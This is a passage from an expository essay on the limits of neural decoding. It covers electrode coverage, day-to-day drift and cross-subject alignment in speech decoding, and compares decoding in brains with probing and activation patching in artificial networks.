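With 10,000 neurons, the signal from a scattered arrangement is one hundredth of the signal from a clustered one. If the neurons are scattered and each sensor has independent noise of the same size, it would take 10,000 sensors to distinguish the faces as well as one sensor would if the neurons were clustered.

*Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports decoding identity from fMRI scans of people, in an area that responds strongly to faces. That experiment used two faces, which is an easier test than five, and people may organise familiar faces differently from how monkeys organise the faces of unfamiliar men. The macaque result therefore doesn't establish a general limit on fMRI, but it does show that a measurement can capture one property well and miss another in the same tissue.

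This also weakens a common check on negative results. Researchers who cannot decode a property often cite their success in decoding something else from the same recording as evidence that the equipment and analysis worked. In the macaque scans, decoding angle would have satisfied that check.

For speech, the risk that a decoder misses information the neurons encode depends on how the neurons are arranged under each contact. A decoder is less likely to miss families of phonemes, because single contacts often respond to a whole family, which suggests that neurons with similar preferences sit close together. It may miss finer distinctions, such as the identity of a familiar voice or the exact word, because neurons could encode these strongly in a scattered pattern that no contact picks up.

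Intracranial recordings can also miss a region. Suppose a property depends on a small patch of cortex and each patient has a 20 percent chance of having an electrode contact there. In a study of five patients, the chance that no patient has one there is $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. With ten patients it is still 11 percent. The real chance may be higher, because doctors place electrodes to meet clinical needs and may leave the same areas unsampled in many patients.

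Pooling data from patients helps when their contacts cover different areas, but the decoder must then handle different inputs from each person. *A scalable self-supervised method for modeling human intracranial recordings during natural behavior* identifies this variation as a main obstacle to using such recordings at scale. A study that fails to decode a property should report which regions it sampled and how strong a signal had to be for the decoder to detect it there.

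Complete access to a network rules out missing coverage, but a decoder can still miss information in the activations. Li and colleagues tested whether language networks can describe activations, including those of a network from a different family. Given activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1, a describer built from Llama answered 30 to 83 percent of factual questions correctly, depending on the topic. A describer built from Ministral and trained on Llama's activations answered at most 20 percent correctly, and almost none for some topics. Both used activations from the same layer, so the second describer's failure is not evidence that those activations lack the information.

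### When the decoder needs refitting

A decoder can also fail on one day after succeeding on another. Most intracranial studies of heard speech use only minutes or hours of data, so they are unlikely to reveal this. *From Minutes to Days* (Evanson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used week-long recordings of patients' brain activity and the sound around them, which increased the training data more than a hundredfold. Decoders pretrained on these recordings did substantially better than decoders trained only on the usual experiments. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data improved it by about the same amount.

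They also found that brain activity carries speech features throughout, but that its global structure "largely drifts across days". This drift can lower scores across sessions, as in the film tests by Zahorodnii and colleagues, so a decoder's failure on a new day is weak evidence that the information has gone.

Suppose that on Monday voiced consonants raise the signal at one contact, and on Thursday they raise it at its neighbour instead. Monday's decoder would do no better than guessing on Thursday, and a refitted one would work perfectly. In general, if Thursday's activity is a reversible linear transformation of Monday's, $h_2=Mh_1$, then a decoder with weights $w$ can give the same output as before by undoing the change:

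$$w^{\mathsf T}h_1=\bigl(w^{\mathsf T}M^{-1}\bigr)h_2.$$

Whether the representation of voicing has persisted depends on what changed. If the electrode moved slightly, the brain may be doing what it did before. If the neurons changed, later stages must have adjusted with them, or the patient would understand speech less well. In that case the brain still represents voicing, but in a different pattern of activity. Or the later stages may now rely on another region instead, even though this activity still carries the information. A refitted decoder would succeed in all three cases.

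Some of the drift could have causes unrelated to the code for speech. During a week of monitoring, patients sleep badly, have seizures, often take changing doses of medication and hear different conversations. Playing the same short set of sounds every day would help to separate these causes, since different conversations could not explain a change in the response to identical sounds. Stimulating the same tissue on different days would test whether it still matters for hearing words.

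Restricting how the decoder may change is more informative than refitting it freely. If rotating the activity is enough to restore accuracy, the distances between sounds have stayed the same, so the decoder passes the check on relations. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* uses a somewhat looser restriction. Its decoder of attempted speech, trained on recordings from inside the cortex, uses a separate affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant shift) for each day and each dataset to bring the recordings into a shared space. The decoder could adapt to a new person with only a linear transformation or brief further training.

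This suggests that much of the code for speech stays the same across days and even people, apart from a change of coordinates. But an affine map doesn't have to preserve distances, since it can stretch some directions and flatten others. Fitting a map with many adjustable weights can also pick out whatever information helps predict phonemes. The result shows that a common decoder is possible, but it doesn't establish that two brains use a common code.

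Swapping two units in a neural network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves everything the network does unchanged, but a probe trained before the swap would then read the wrong unit. Researchers would not conclude that the network had lost a representation, because they can see that the outgoing weights moved too. Brain researchers usually cannot check for the equivalent change.

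### What carries over between brains and networks

Researchers have borrowed decoding methods in both directions, though they know far more about one system than the other.

| | Heard speech in the brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Responses to the same sound vary | The same input gives the same activations, apart from rounding |
| Coverage | Contacts in a few areas, chosen for clinical reasons | Every layer |
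| Repeatability | Limited time with a patient whose brain changes | Unlimited runs on exact copies |
| Access to units | Each contact sums many neurons | Each unit separately |
| Intervention | Current or surgery affects a whole patch of tissue | Researchers can change any activation to any value |
| Later stages | Connections mostly unknown | All weights known, but their combined effect is hard to work out |

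Successful decoding is more informative in brains than in networks, because brain recordings are noisy and a network's activations usually preserve the whole input. Researchers can add noise to a network to imitate a recording, but they have to guess the noise's size and structure. If they guess wrong, a decoder that works on the noisy network may still fail on a patient's recordings.

Coverage and access to individual units matter mainly when decoding fails. If a decoder finds nothing in a brain recording, the information may still be in tissue the electrodes didn't sample, whereas a network study can check every layer. Simulated electrodes that average over a network's units could show how averaging hides information, but the size of the problem in the brain depends on how real neurons are arranged. Recordings from single neurons are better evidence on that than any simulation.

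Researchers can repeat experiments far more easily on networks than on brains, so statistical results from networks may look stronger than they are. A probe tested on millions of words can score significantly above chance even when the effect is tiny. Researchers can also retrain a network from different random starting weights and check whether a finding recurs. The nearest equivalent for the brain is to test more patients, who also differ in age, illness and electrode placement.

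The greatest advantage of networks is probably the power to intervene on them, and activation patching has no close equivalent in speech cortex. However, Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor in a microprocessor and still had trouble saying what each one did. The logic of the test also applies to the brain, particularly the need to predict a specific change in behaviour before intervening.

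Researchers know less about the later stages of a network than it first appears, because the weights show what form a reading can take but don't directly show which readings the network performs. In the brain, researchers seldom know even the form. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which recommends neuroscience methods to people who study networks, repeats a warning from Kriegeskorte and Douglas that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation.

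The most persuasive part of Jonas and Kording's argument is that if a method gives false results on a network with perfect recordings, recording more neurons will not by itself make the method valid for the brain. A method's success on a network is weaker support for using it on the brain, because it may depend on clean data, complete access or a format that the network happens to use. Error rates carry over to the brain least. A false discovery rate of 46 percent in a speech recogniser would not mean that 46 percent of findings about auditory cortex were false.
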